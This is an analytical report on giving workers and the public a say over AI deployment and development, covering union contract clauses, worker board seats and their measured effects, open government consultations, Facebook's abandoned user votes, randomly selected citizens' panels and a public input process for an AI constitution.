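Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026) announced that 90.38% of voters had approved a renewed contract with the studios, which runs until 1 May 2030. According to the WGA's summary, studios that license writers' scripts to train a commercial AI system must give the union written notice, and the union can ask to discuss the licence, including payment. Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026) notes that the studios did not commit to paying. Writers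 therefore gained information about these deals but no power to stop them. Their right not to use AI is stronger because each writer can exercise it alone. Some Google DeepMind staff want a similar right to refuse projects.

Journalists at Politico have a clause that comes closer to a safety rule. It requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. It also requires AI used in newsgathering to meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) describes how two products broke these rules. One published live summaries of political events without human editing, and the other generated reports for subscribers that contained what the arbitrator called "glaring errors".

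The union won, but slowly. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*, it filed its first grievances in August 2024, and the arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025. In May 2026, about 21 months after the first grievance, the company agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries. Management said it respected the ruling but had to "adapt quickly" to a changing industry (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*). A union could avoid such a delay by negotiating a clause that keeps a disputed tool switched off until the arbitrator rules.

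National Nurses United (NNU), the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in 2024. Over 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026). The exact share is uncertain, because NNU campaigns to keep unproven AI out of clinical care and the results help its case, and because nurses who were already worried may have been more likely to respond. The survey is still good evidence that many nurses distrust their employers on AI, but it does not measure how often the tools harm patients.

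Nurses in New York have since bargained over AI. Members of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), an NNU affiliate, went on strike at three hospital systems on 12 January 2026, with staffing, pay and health benefits also in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that about 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified three-year contracts on 11 February. A union leader quoted by NYSNA said the contracts included safeguards against AI for the first time.

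Nurses at the third system, NewYork-Presbyterian, settled later that month. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which is hostile to the union's leadership, reports that the nurses' contract requires the two sides to meet and discuss if AI reduces staffing. The hospital can presumably go ahead after the discussion.

A dispute at Montefiore followed within five months. NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) accuses the hospital of breaking the new contract by planning to replace 12 nurses with AI software. These nurses read patients' charts and argue with insurers who refuse to pay for care. They asked Montefiore to stop the layoffs and keep a licensed nurse on the final review. This is the union's account, and Montefiore may read the contract differently. A clause requiring a nurse's signature on every final review would leave less room for dispute than a general promise of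 safeguards, because anyone could check for the signature.

### How workers could reach a release or a pause

Contracts like these cover employers that use AI. Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain, wants workers to share control of the companies that build it. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025), she argues that regulators will always lag behind because AI keeps changing and insiders learn about it first. She thinks whistleblower protection is too weak, since companies can offset it with generous departure packages and non-disclosure agreements. She proposes giving insiders a regular part in decisions instead.

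She proposes a second chamber beside the board, elected by workers, like the House of Commons beside the House of Lords. The two chambers would choose top management together, and each could veto the company's main strategic decisions. Workers could therefore block a release if the company's rules counted it as a main strategic decision.

A veto is less useful for starting a pause, because a training run already under way needs no new decision. The rules could solve this by requiring both chambers to approve every large training run and every restart. OpenAI would then have needed its workers' consent to resume training on 1 October 2026.

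Ferreras is also the first author of a report that Spain's labour ministry commissioned and published in February 2026. The International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work's *Towards a Right to Shape AI*, a booklet based on the report, proposes that workers elect one third of the board in firms with 50 to 1,000 employees and half in larger ones. OpenAI would have been in the first group in November 2023, when it had about 770 employees, but it and Anthropic are now both large enough for the second.

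On a board of twelve, one third of the seats is four. To delay a launch, the worker directors would need votes from three of the other eight directors. With six seats, they could block a proposal by voting together, unless the chair had a casting vote. The booklet cites Germany as a model for equal representation, but full parity exists there only in coal and steel. In other German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers hold half the seats, though as Ferreras notes, the owners' side provides the chair, who can break a tie.

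Board seats also give workers a say only in decisions that reach the board. German worker representatives sit on a supervisory board, which appoints executives and approves certain major transactions but does not run the company. An AI developer that copied this model would have to add model releases to the list of decisions that need the board's approval.

The committee's other main proposal is to require works councils' consent for any AI system that affects work or how the company organises it. In multinationals, the decision would need a majority on both the board and the European Works Council, which currently has only the right to be informed and consulted. The company would pay for two experts a year, one of them on AI.

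A works council's veto would not normally cover a public release, but it could cover a developer's use of its own models. For example, the council could refuse to let AI agents take over part of the company's research. That matters for safety because a model can do damage before its release. However, European Works Councils exist only in companies with at least 1,000 employees in the EU and at least 150 in each of two member states, which may exclude some American developers.

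The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, published in 2024, lists measures that developers could adopt without a new law. These include worker committees with a say over matters usually left to management, and a stakeholder council of experts and members of the public, which could hold a board seat. Neither body could stop a release unless the company agreed to be bound by its decisions. Juries of specialists could score how severe a model's test results were, and a developer could make this a real check by promising not to release any model above a certain score.

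The strongest option is a "golden share", which an outside organisation would hold and could use as an emergency brake if the company violated its mission in specified ways. One such violation might be releasing a model above a danger threshold without the promised safeguards. If the wording also covered training, the holder could force the company to pause it. The holder would need access to test results to know when to act.

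*Shared Code* also describes the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks, which in 2021 created employee shares with ten times the normal votes. This approach is flawed for safety decisions because it gives the most power to the employees who own the most shares, and they have the most to gain from a launch. Giving each employee one vote would avoid this problem.

### What economists have measured

The best evidence on the effects of giving workers board seats comes from a German reform. Until August 1994, even small new stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. The reform abolished this rule for newly founded corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while older ones had to keep it. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compares corporations founded shortly before and after the change. As a check, it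 makes the same comparison for limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

They found no effect on wages, on pay differences within companies or on the share of income that went to workers. They also found no sign that worker directors discouraged investment. Companies with worker directors seem to have had more fixed capital (about 40–50% more in an earlier version of the paper), but the estimates are imprecise.

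*Voice at Work* (2021), by Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, studied a weaker right. From 1991, Finnish companies with at least 150 employees had to give workers representation on a board or an advisory body if they asked for it. The study compared companies above and below that size, before and after the law. Productivity and company survival rose slightly. But workers were no less likely to quit, and job quality improved little if at all. Interviews and surveys suggested that the representatives helped information flow but did not gain much power.

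*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviews the wider research and finds that codetermination has zero or small positive effects. It suggests that codetermination laws give workers little authority, and that countries with these laws already had a lot of informal cooperation between workers and managers.

These results weaken the claim that worker directors would ruin an AI developer, and equally the claim that a minority of seats would let them change its strategy. If four worker directors out of twelve couldn't raise wages, they may not be able to delay a profitable launch either. A true veto might have larger effects, but few companies have ever given workers one, so the research can't show what it would do.

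None of these studies measured the safety of a company's products, and the finding on investment is ambiguous. *Shared Code* cites research linking codetermination to higher investment and treats this as a sign of long-term thinking. That may be true in a factory, but at an AI developer, higher investment could mean buying more computing power and training larger models sooner. The Finnish result is more encouraging for safety, because a board that hears about problems earlier can act on them even if worker directors never win a vote.

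### Shares, jobs and delay

*Shared Code* concedes that employees with large financial stakes can't be relied on to act in the public interest, and the 2023 letter from OpenAI's staff shows how decisively such employees can use their power. The directors whom investors choose have the same conflict of interest, so adding worker directors need not make a board less cautious. A company could reduce the conflict by reserving some worker seats for people who own few or no shares. The committee's booklet offers a step that would help, as it calls for companies to identify all the workers in their supply chains, including those who prepare training data, with a view to giving them representation.

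Worker representatives may also put jobs before public safety. At Montefiore, the union's concern for nurses' jobs and its concern for patients led it to the same position. They would conflict if software caught more errors than the nurses it replaced. At an AI developer, representatives might oppose a long pause because they feared layoffs. The booklet proposes tying worker directors closely to national unions, which take a broader view than the staff of one company. But unions exist largely to protect jobs, so this would solve only part of the problem at best. It would be safer to have worker directors decide alongside people with no job at stake, such as members of the public.

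Delay is a much more serious problem for some decisions than for others. Politico's 60-day notice period is more than five times as long as OpenAI's September pause. A company that finds a model attacking other people's computers should stop the model at once and consult afterwards. Restarting or releasing the model is rarely as urgent, so a consent requirement does the least harm there. If a security tool is needed urgently, representatives could allow temporary use that expires unless they approve it.

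Finally, rights are of little use to representatives who lack the time or knowledge to exercise them. A representative who receives a 90-page technical report on Friday and has to vote on Monday, for example, would struggle to assess it. In Arnstein's Philadelphia example, residents could negotiate as partners partly because they had money for their own planners. In workplaces with 200 or more employees, German law frees at least one works council member from ordinary duties on full pay.

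In America, the Center for Labor and a Just Economy proposes elected "AI impact monitors" for workplaces that use AI to watch staff or make important decisions about them. Workers could elect a colleague or an outsider, such as a computer scientist. Monitors would get paid time for training, the cost of which employers could recover through a tax credit, and would report anonymised complaints to regulators. They would have no veto. Workplaces would not need a union to have monitors, which matters because industries highly exposed to AI, such as finance and legal services, are among the least unionised, according to the Roosevelt Institute.

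Monitors would still depend on employers to reveal which systems they use. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* therefore calls for a law requiring employers to disclose their monitoring and automated decision systems in a form that workers can act on. It also calls on Congress to clarify workers' right to bargain about AI.

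## Opening a consultation or a vote to everyone

Union contracts, works councils and board seats give a say only to people who work for the company. Users and citizens have nothing comparable, so organisations usually ask for their views in an open consultation, which anyone may answer. A few have let everyone vote. With either method, the organiser doesn't have to choose participants, but those who take part are usually few and seldom representative of everyone else.

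### Running an open consultation

The organiser first needs a decision that is still open. An AI developer might ask how much time outside experts should get to test each new model before its release.

Next, the organiser should say what the answers can change, who will decide and when. For example, a company might say, "We will test every model, and your answers can affect only how long the tests last." Many people would like more influence than that, but they will know not to spend time on arguments the company does not intend to consider.

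The question should use plain words and mention the drawbacks of each option. "Comment on the adequacy of third-party evaluation windows" will attract specialists. Far more people could answer this version: "Longer tests may find more dangers, but everyone waits longer for the model. Should testers get two weeks, six weeks or more?" A final question, such as "What have we overlooked?", lets people raise points the organiser did not think of.

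A notice on the company's website mostly reaches people who already follow the company. The company could show the question to users inside the product, and libraries, unions and patient groups could pass it on to people who don't use the product. Some of those people will need a paper form or a phone number.

Sorting the answers takes longer than organisers may expect. At five minutes each, 10,000 answers would keep one person busy for about five months. OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes a government project in which AI tools summarised the answers but staff still read every one. This saves less time than relying on the summaries alone, but staff are less likely to miss an unusual answer that a summary leaves out.

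Finally, the organiser should publish a reply that lists the main arguments, says what changed and gives reasons for rejecting the rest.

### Three governments ask about AI

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares open consultations on AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia. The rates in the table are based on populations of about 340 million, 27 million and 53 million.

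| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models that anyone can download | Safe and responsible AI | A national plan for adopting AI |
| Open for comments | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Submissions | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Per million people | 1.0 | 19 | 1.4 |
| Largest groups | Individuals 74%, firms 9% | Individuals 36%, firms 24% (of 447 public submissions) | Academia 58%, private sector 25% |

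The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Most people answered only a few, and some seemed confused by them. The agency's head publicised the call for comments at think tanks in Washington, but Aaronson and Moreno found little sign of other outreach. On 21 March, six days before comments closed, the agency's head said it had "listened to concerns". The agency's July report mentioned the consultation but didn't show how the comments had influenced the report.

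Colombia's science ministry gave people just over a week to comment on its draft plan. It had finished the draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry published the final plan, which had the same structure as the draft, six days after comments closed. It told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and included relevant ones. The team could have done so with only 73 responses, but outsiders can't check because the ministry did not mark any changes.

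Australia made more effort to involve people. It published a discussion paper, held a virtual town hall for 345 people and ran eleven roundtables for another 204. More people may have attended these events than responded in writing, though some probably did both. In January 2024 the government published a response that linked concerns raised in the consultation to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards.

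The longer deadline and the events probably help explain why Australia's rate was almost 20 times the American rate. Aaronson and Moreno add that the consultation overlapped with the official report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. Australians had just learned how badly an automated system can treat people, so they may have felt they had more at stake.

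The share of submissions from ordinary citizens is less certain than the table makes it look. The Australian Government said "over 20%" of submissions came from individuals, well below the 36% in the study. The 63 private submissions can't explain the gap, because even if they all came from organisations, individuals would still make up 32%. The government and the researchers probably classified some respondents differently.

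Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments acknowledged comments but none was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, whose reply took up suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurance industry body and an anonymous individual. Their wider worry is easier to support, as they cite an OECD finding that, on average across member countries, only 32% of people think a government would be likely to adopt views from a public consultation. This measures external efficacy, and it suggests that many people who don't respond to a call for comments expect officials to disregard the responses.

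### Why the American action plan drew more comments

In February 2025 the White House asked for views on a national AI Action Plan. It had received 8,755 comments when the consultation closed on 15 March, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). NITRD, the federal office for computing research that helped run the consultation, now has 10,068 on its official page. That is about 30 per million people, or 30 times NTIA's rate.

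Both calls were open for about five weeks, so the time allowed doesn't explain the difference, but the subject probably does. NTIA asked detailed questions about one technical issue, whereas the White House left its request open-ended, so anyone with an opinion on AI could answer. Mintz's review of early submissions begins with the use of copyrighted work to train AI models. Writers and artists had income at stake in that dispute and already had associations that could ask them to comment. A plan ordered by the president also attracts more news coverage than an agency's inquiry. The two totals don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

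The larger response did not come from a special effort to reach ordinary people. The White House (2025) listed academia, industry groups, companies, and state, local and tribal governments as those whose views it had sought.

Malaysia consulted on an AI safety bill in July 2026, but a count of the responses is hard to find. Canada's consultation on its next AI strategy is the nearest substitute with detailed figures. The Government of Canada's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports more than 11,300 participants in October 2025, or about 270 per million people. Canada used an online questionnaire, which takes less effort than writing a submission, but participants gave only about 64,600 answers to its 26 questions, an average of fewer than six each.

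The exercise drew criticism despite its high turnout. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, describes a group that called the questionnaire biased towards particular outcomes, boycotted it and started a rival People's Consultation on AI. The rival consultation drew 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*. The official summary did not mention the controversy. People who object to how a question is framed may refuse to answer it, so their view will be missing from the results unless the organiser looks for it elsewhere.

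### Facebook lets its users vote

In early 2009 Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information after they had left. After users protested, the company withdrew the change, and Facebook (2009) announced that users would vote on its main policy documents. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part. Facebook alone would still decide on the timing and launch of products. An AI developer that copied these rules would let users vote on its terms of service but not on the release of a model.

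After the first vote, a proposed change went to a ballot only if more than 7,000 Facebook users commented on it. *A Democracy called Facebook?* (Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos) reports eleven such proposals, two of which reached the ballot.

| Vote | Users | Ballots needed | Ballots cast | Choice of most voters | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | Over 600,000 (0.3%) | New rules (74%) | Adopted the new rules |
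| June 2012 | 900 million | 270 million | 342,632 (0.04%) | Old rules (87%) | Adopted the new rules |
| December 2012 | Over 1 billion | 300 million | 668,872 (under 0.07%) | Old rules (88%) | Adopted the new rules and ended the votes |

With a billion users, the 30% rule required

0.3 × 1,000,000,000 = 300,000,000 ballots,

which is about twice as many as Americans cast in a presidential election. The December vote brought in one ballot for every 450 it needed. In 2009 Facebook had said it would consider lowering the threshold, according to InternetNews' *Facebook Adopting New Usage Policies*, but it never did. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* points out that growth made the 7,000 comments easier to reach and the 30% turnout harder. Users therefore found it easier to trigger votes that they had almost no chance of making binding.

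Before the final ballot, Facebook's vice-president for communications explained why the company wanted to end user votes. Schrage (2012), in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, wrote that the rule letting users trigger a vote by commenting had encouraged quantity over quality. He also cited Facebook's growth and its new status as a listed company accountable to regulators around the world. He was defending company policy. His complaint about quality was fair, but it was a reason to change how users triggered a vote, not to abolish voting. Regulators can punish a company for breaking the law, but they do not give its users a choice between lawful policies.

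### Why so few users voted

Poor notice is the easiest explanation for low turnout to test. *Your Voice–Your Vote?* (Schaeffer, 2012) reports that before the June 2012 vote, Facebook notified only users who had "liked" its governance page. That was about 2 million people, or 0.2% of users. Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote* reports that the company emailed more than a billion users in December. The number of ballots roughly doubled. Even if the emails caused the whole increase, they produced only about one extra vote for every 3,000 users.

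Better notice might have raised turnout. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from around the final vote and found many complaints about notice, including from people whose email had gone to a spam folder. They argue that Facebook could have used the methods that had raised turnout in the 2010 American elections, when it showed users which friends had voted. But even a hundred times the December turnout would have fallen far short of 30%.

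The documents were also hard to understand. In 2009 the old and new rules overlapped so much that working out the difference took "an hour of eye-strain", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). In June 2012 the proposed version ran to 37,000 characters, and Schaeffer complained that users had no summary. Users had to accept or reject the whole package. The final vote included a much simpler question, whether users should keep their vote, but turnout was still below 0.1%.

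An unreachable threshold gives users who know about it a good reason not to vote. In the participation formula, p is close to zero if a vote counts only when 300 million others also vote. But many users probably never learned about the threshold, and the same 30% rule applied in 2009, when turnout was at least four times as high as in either 2012 vote. Users may have cared more about the 2009 vote because it was new and followed a public protest.

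Low stakes therefore seem to explain most of the abstention. Most people used Facebook to keep up with friends, and neither set of rules would have made an obvious difference to their day. The other explanations still matter, because a long document or a missed email can easily keep a user who sees little at stake from voting. The threshold explains why the votes had no effect better than it explains why people abstained. *Effective Voice* (2020) adds that some users may have disliked both choices, which can't be inferred from turnout figures.

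A company that holds a similar vote could measure these influences by giving random groups of users a prominent notice, a one-page summary or a lower threshold, and comparing how many in each group vote.

### Setting a threshold

If Facebook had lowered the threshold to 500,000 ballots, the December vote would have bound the company. But about 589,000 people, most of them probably far more interested in privacy than the average user, would then have decided for a billion users.

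Turnout thresholds also affect who gains from abstention. In 2012, Facebook's management wanted the new rules and would get them if most users didn't vote. Opponents in some national referendums have likewise urged people to stay at home so that the vote would be invalid. A company that holds a vote should not be able to benefit from advertising it badly.

One option is to have an open vote trigger a review of a decision instead of settling it. For example, if 500,000 users objected to a change, the company could be required to suspend it until a random sample of users had considered it. This would take time, but it would mean that a small group could delay a decision but not make it.

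City platforms use different rules to choose which ideas get attention. Decide Madrid withdraws petitions that do not reach a set level of support within a year, and only two reached it in the first year, according to *Interactive Discovery System for Direct Democracy* (2018). *Online platforms of public participation* (2020) describes how Reykjavik's council reviews the five most popular ideas each month and publishes its response. Reykjavik's rule guarantees that participants get some answers even when few people vote, but the council may then have to study an idea that hardly anyone supports.

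### Campaigns, lawyers and automated comments

Organised campaigns can fill a consultation with identical messages. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, built a website that helped users reach the 7,000 comments needed to trigger Facebook's June 2012 vote. Many pasted in the same sentence. The tactic annoyed Facebook but was not dishonest, since the people were real and agreed with the message. Other users pasted declarations meant to stop Facebook from using their data, but these had no legal effect. The organiser of a consultation can treat identical messages as one argument and record how many people sent it, so that the messages don't crowd out other comments but are still taken into account.

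Companies have a different advantage because they pay people to watch for consultations. Malaysia's consultation on its proposed AI Governance Bill was open from 10 to 31 July 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) summarised the proposals in an alert, and eight days before the deadline, Access Partnership's *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026) urged companies to respond. A delivery rider is unlikely to receive such an alert. Three weeks may have been enough time for a legal department but too little for a tenants' group that meets once a month. The government expects to present the bill in early 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026), so it still had time to act on the responses.

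Individuals sometimes send more submissions than companies do. In Australia, individuals sent 161 of the 447 public submissions, while firms and trade associations sent 136. In NTIA's consultation, firms and trade associations sent only 39 of 326. But companies may have more influence than these counts suggest, because a lawyer's submission is more likely to include wording that an official can copy into a rule.

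False comments were a problem even before modern AI. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 American proposal about internet rules were fake. One college student submitted more than 7 million of them. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a health insurance proposal in Idaho. They made up more than half of all comments, and people who later tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss told the officials what he had done so they could remove the comments. Current models write far better and cost very little to run, so organisers can't rely on spotting fakes by their style.

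A comment written with AI can still be genuine, because AI can help someone who finds writing hard, or who is answering in a second language, to explain a real experience. The organiser should therefore check whether a real person is behind the comment, not whether AI helped write it. Identity checks may also deter some people from commenting. Of the 241 individuals who answered NTIA, 81 did so anonymously, and some of them might not have written otherwise.

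Genuine comments can still come from a vocal minority. NTIA's anonymous respondents strongly favoured openly available AI systems, but this is weak evidence of what Americans in general wanted.

| Problem | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Organised campaigns | Group identical messages and publish how many people sent each | People who used a template may feel that their view counted for less |
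| Company lawyers outnumber citizens | Allow at least two months, and pay community groups to help people respond | Money and a later decision |
| Fake comments written by AI | Confirm an email address or phone number, and judge arguments by their evidence | Deters people who want to stay anonymous, and determined cheats can still buy phone numbers |
| Loud minorities | Never present the results as public opinion, and put the same question to a random sample | The price of a survey |

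### Finding what nobody thought to ask

All four problems matter much less when an organiser is looking for facts and objections than when it is counting comments, because one person who knows about a danger is enough to alert the organiser to it. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people would probably miss that person, while an open call gives them a chance to come forward. Even NTIA's rate of one comment per million people could be enough if people with relevant knowledge wrote in.

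Several of the 65 submissions to the rival Canadian consultation cited a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account for violent activity but had not told the police. The case raises the question of when an AI developer should report a dangerous user, which officials writing a questionnaire about national strategy could easily overlook. Whether that question deserves an answer doesn't depend on how many people raised it.

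Comments also influenced Facebook more clearly than votes did. *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) said that the company had handled more than 150,000 comments since 2009 and made dozens of substantive changes. After the final vote, *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) credited comments and talks with regulators for clearer wording on how Facebook shared data with its affiliates. This is the company's own account, and Engelmann and colleagues thought comments had little or no influence on decisions. Still, a vote on a whole document could only show that users disliked it, while commenters could point to the sentence that needed to change.

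## Recruiting a representative panel of the public

People who answer an open consultation select themselves, so their answers can't show what the public as a whole would accept. Organisers of a citizens' panel reduce this problem by choosing members by lot, a method called sortition. They invite thousands of people at random, then select members from those who accept so that the panel resembles the population.

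### From the first letter to the promised reply

An AI developer might want a panel to advise on how strict its pre-release safety tests should be. To recruit one, it first needs as complete a list of the public as possible. Its own user list would exclude everyone who avoids its products, including many who distrust them. In 2026, the organisers of a panel on AI in Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, combined voter and tax records and posted 15,000 letters. They also delivered about 250 by hand to social services and care providers to reach people who might have no permanent address, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*.

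The invitation letter should give the dates, the payment and what will happen to the panel's recommendations. People who accept the invitation fill in a short form about traits such as age, education and attitude to AI. The organiser sets a quota for each group and fills it by drawing members at random from that group, which is called stratified selection. If a member drops out, the organiser draws a replacement from the same group.

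Payment matters because a shift worker or a single parent gives up more than a pensioner does to attend for four days. At a hypothetical rate of $150 a day, paying 100 members for four days would cost $60,000, plus travel and childcare.

Members then need a balanced briefing. In this case they should hear from the developer's own testers, from an outside evaluator who thinks the tests are too short, and from customers who would lose money if a release were late. The developer shouldn't choose all the speakers, and members should be able to call others. Members should also know who employs each speaker. In Snohomish, for example, one speaker was a city councillor who also works for Dell.

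Most of the discussion takes place in small groups, each with a facilitator who keeps confident speakers from taking over. Members then vote on each recommendation, preferably in secret so that nobody feels pressure to agree. The organiser should publish the count and let members who voted against a recommendation add their reasons, because one that passed by 51 votes to 49 deserves a different reply from one that passed by 95 to 5.

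Before it sends the first invitation letter, the developer should promise to respond to the panel's proposals. It should say who will reply and by when, and that person should give reasons for every proposal the developer rejects. The Snohomish County Council agreed beforehand to receive its panel's proposals and respond to them. A company could go further and promise to adopt any proposal that 80% of members support unless its board votes against it and publishes its reasons.

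### What quotas can correct

In this invented example, the developer invites 10,000 people to fill a panel of 100 seats. Half trust AI companies and accept at a rate of 6%, while the other half distrust the companies and accept at a rate of 2%.

| | Trusting half | Distrustful half |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Volunteers | 300 | 100 |
| Likely seats in a simple draw | 75 | 25 |
| Seats with quotas | 50 | 50 |
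| A volunteer's chance of a seat with quotas | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |

Without quotas, trusting people would probably hold three-quarters of the seats. With quotas, the higher chance of selection for distrustful volunteers exactly offsets their lower acceptance rate:

0.06 × 1/6 = 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01

Each half therefore supplies one panel member for every hundred people invited.

Quotas correct only for traits that the organiser measured. Suppose that 2,000 of the 5,000 distrustful people think the company will ignore the panel, and that 0.5% of them accept the invitation, compared with 3% of the other 3,000. The 100 distrustful volunteers would then include only 10 who expect the panel to be ignored. About five of those 10 would get one of the 50 seats for distrustful people, when the group's proportional share would be 20. The panel would look balanced on trust but have too few people with this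 belief. The organiser could set a quota for the belief too, but only if the form asked about it.

Quotas are harder to set for trust than for age because no census records trust. The organiser has to estimate the share of distrustful people from a survey, which they may also refuse to answer.

The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland to recruit a panel on AI (*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire, 177 said they could attend all four days, and 40 took part.

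| Share of each group | Answered the questionnaire | Volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a university-level degree | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Places themselves on the political right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The selection overcorrected for the surplus of graduates but only partly corrected the shortage of people on the right. In a group this small, 8.1% is three people. The first column may not match the population either, since only about a tenth of those invited answered. The centre thinks the technical subject put off people who didn't feel familiar with AI, so those with low internal efficacy may have dropped out before the organisers could measure them. The report also describes the 40 members as regular voters. The organisers set no quota for voting habits, so the panel probably still had too few people who seldom take part in politics.

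### Three panels on AI

Besides the Swiss panel, public bodies in Germany and the United States held panels on AI in 2026.

| | French-speaking Switzerland | North Rhine-Westphalia | Snohomish County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | November 2025 | April to June 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| Subject | AI in society | AI and digital tools in old age and care | AI in county administration |
| Invited | 7,000 | 5,000 | About 15,250 |
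| Volunteered | 177 (2.5%) | 376 (7.5%) | Not reported |
| Took part | 40 | 78 | 29 |
| Length | 4 days | 8 days | About 40 hours |
| Next step | Published report | Debate in the state parliament, then a committee | Response from the county council |

The German acceptance rate was three times the Swiss one, although members had to give up twice as many days. In the participation formula, a guaranteed debate in parliament may have raised p, and care in old age affects almost every family, which raises B. The Swiss centre also blames its own short deadlines. Two rates are too few to show how much each of these factors mattered.

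Random invitations reached people who would not have volunteered. Eva Dalyan, a care worker on the German panel, at first thought her invitation was a joke. "I didn't go to university, I've got nothing to do with politics," she told a newspaper quoted in Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*. Her panel recommended a chatbot that would answer questions about care and submit applications, with local staff available for people who want to talk to a person. It also favoured wider use of robots in nursing homes. The members presented their proposals to the president of the state parliament on 23 June 2026.

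The Snohomish panel dealt more directly with safety. Its members wanted a person to remain responsible for any decision about a resident's rights or benefits. They also asked the county to disclose which systems it uses, have them checked regularly for errors and bias, and pilot each new one before wider use. The council has the power to make these safety decisions about installing AI. It received the panel's report on 8 July 2026 and can still reject any of the proposals. An article by the German association Mehr Demokratie, written with the help of AI, praises the quality of the members' work, but the association promotes citizens' panels and so isn't neutral.

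The Swiss members made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, help for people who have to change careers, and labels for work made by humans. They also called for limits on AI systems making decisions on their own. These limits are closer to the risks of advanced models than anything the other two panels are reported to have proposed, but they include no rule for when a developer should release a model or pause training. The public may well be interested in such rules, as 63% of respondents to the Swiss questionnaire were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable.

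Neither a county council nor a German state parliament can delay a model's release. National governments have more power over developers, which is one reason to hold panels at that level. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a recommendation that the British government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. A permanent assembly could also respond faster to a problem because it wouldn't have to recruit members first.

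### Anthropic's public constitution

AI developers have mostly used online surveys and experiments instead of full citizens' panels. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to ["Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"] (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had neither read nor talked about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have removed a large part of the public.

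Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They read instructions but did not hear from experts or discuss the statements with one another. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators reduced to 275. The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that a change to the constitution could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". OpenAI later faced much the same question over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The moderators were right that a list of principles for training can't make a model contact the police, but they could have passed the statement to whoever decides when Anthropic contacts the police.

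To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. The score for a statement s is the product of the shares of each group that agreed with it:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95. This put the cut-off at 0.723. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.475 and would fail, although almost 80% of all participants support it.

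*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, treats the exercise as a step towards more democratic AI but criticizes it for involving a kind of majority rule. The score partly addresses this objection, because the larger group can't simply outvote the smaller one. But the score does not protect a minority whose members are spread across both groups, as deaf users might be.

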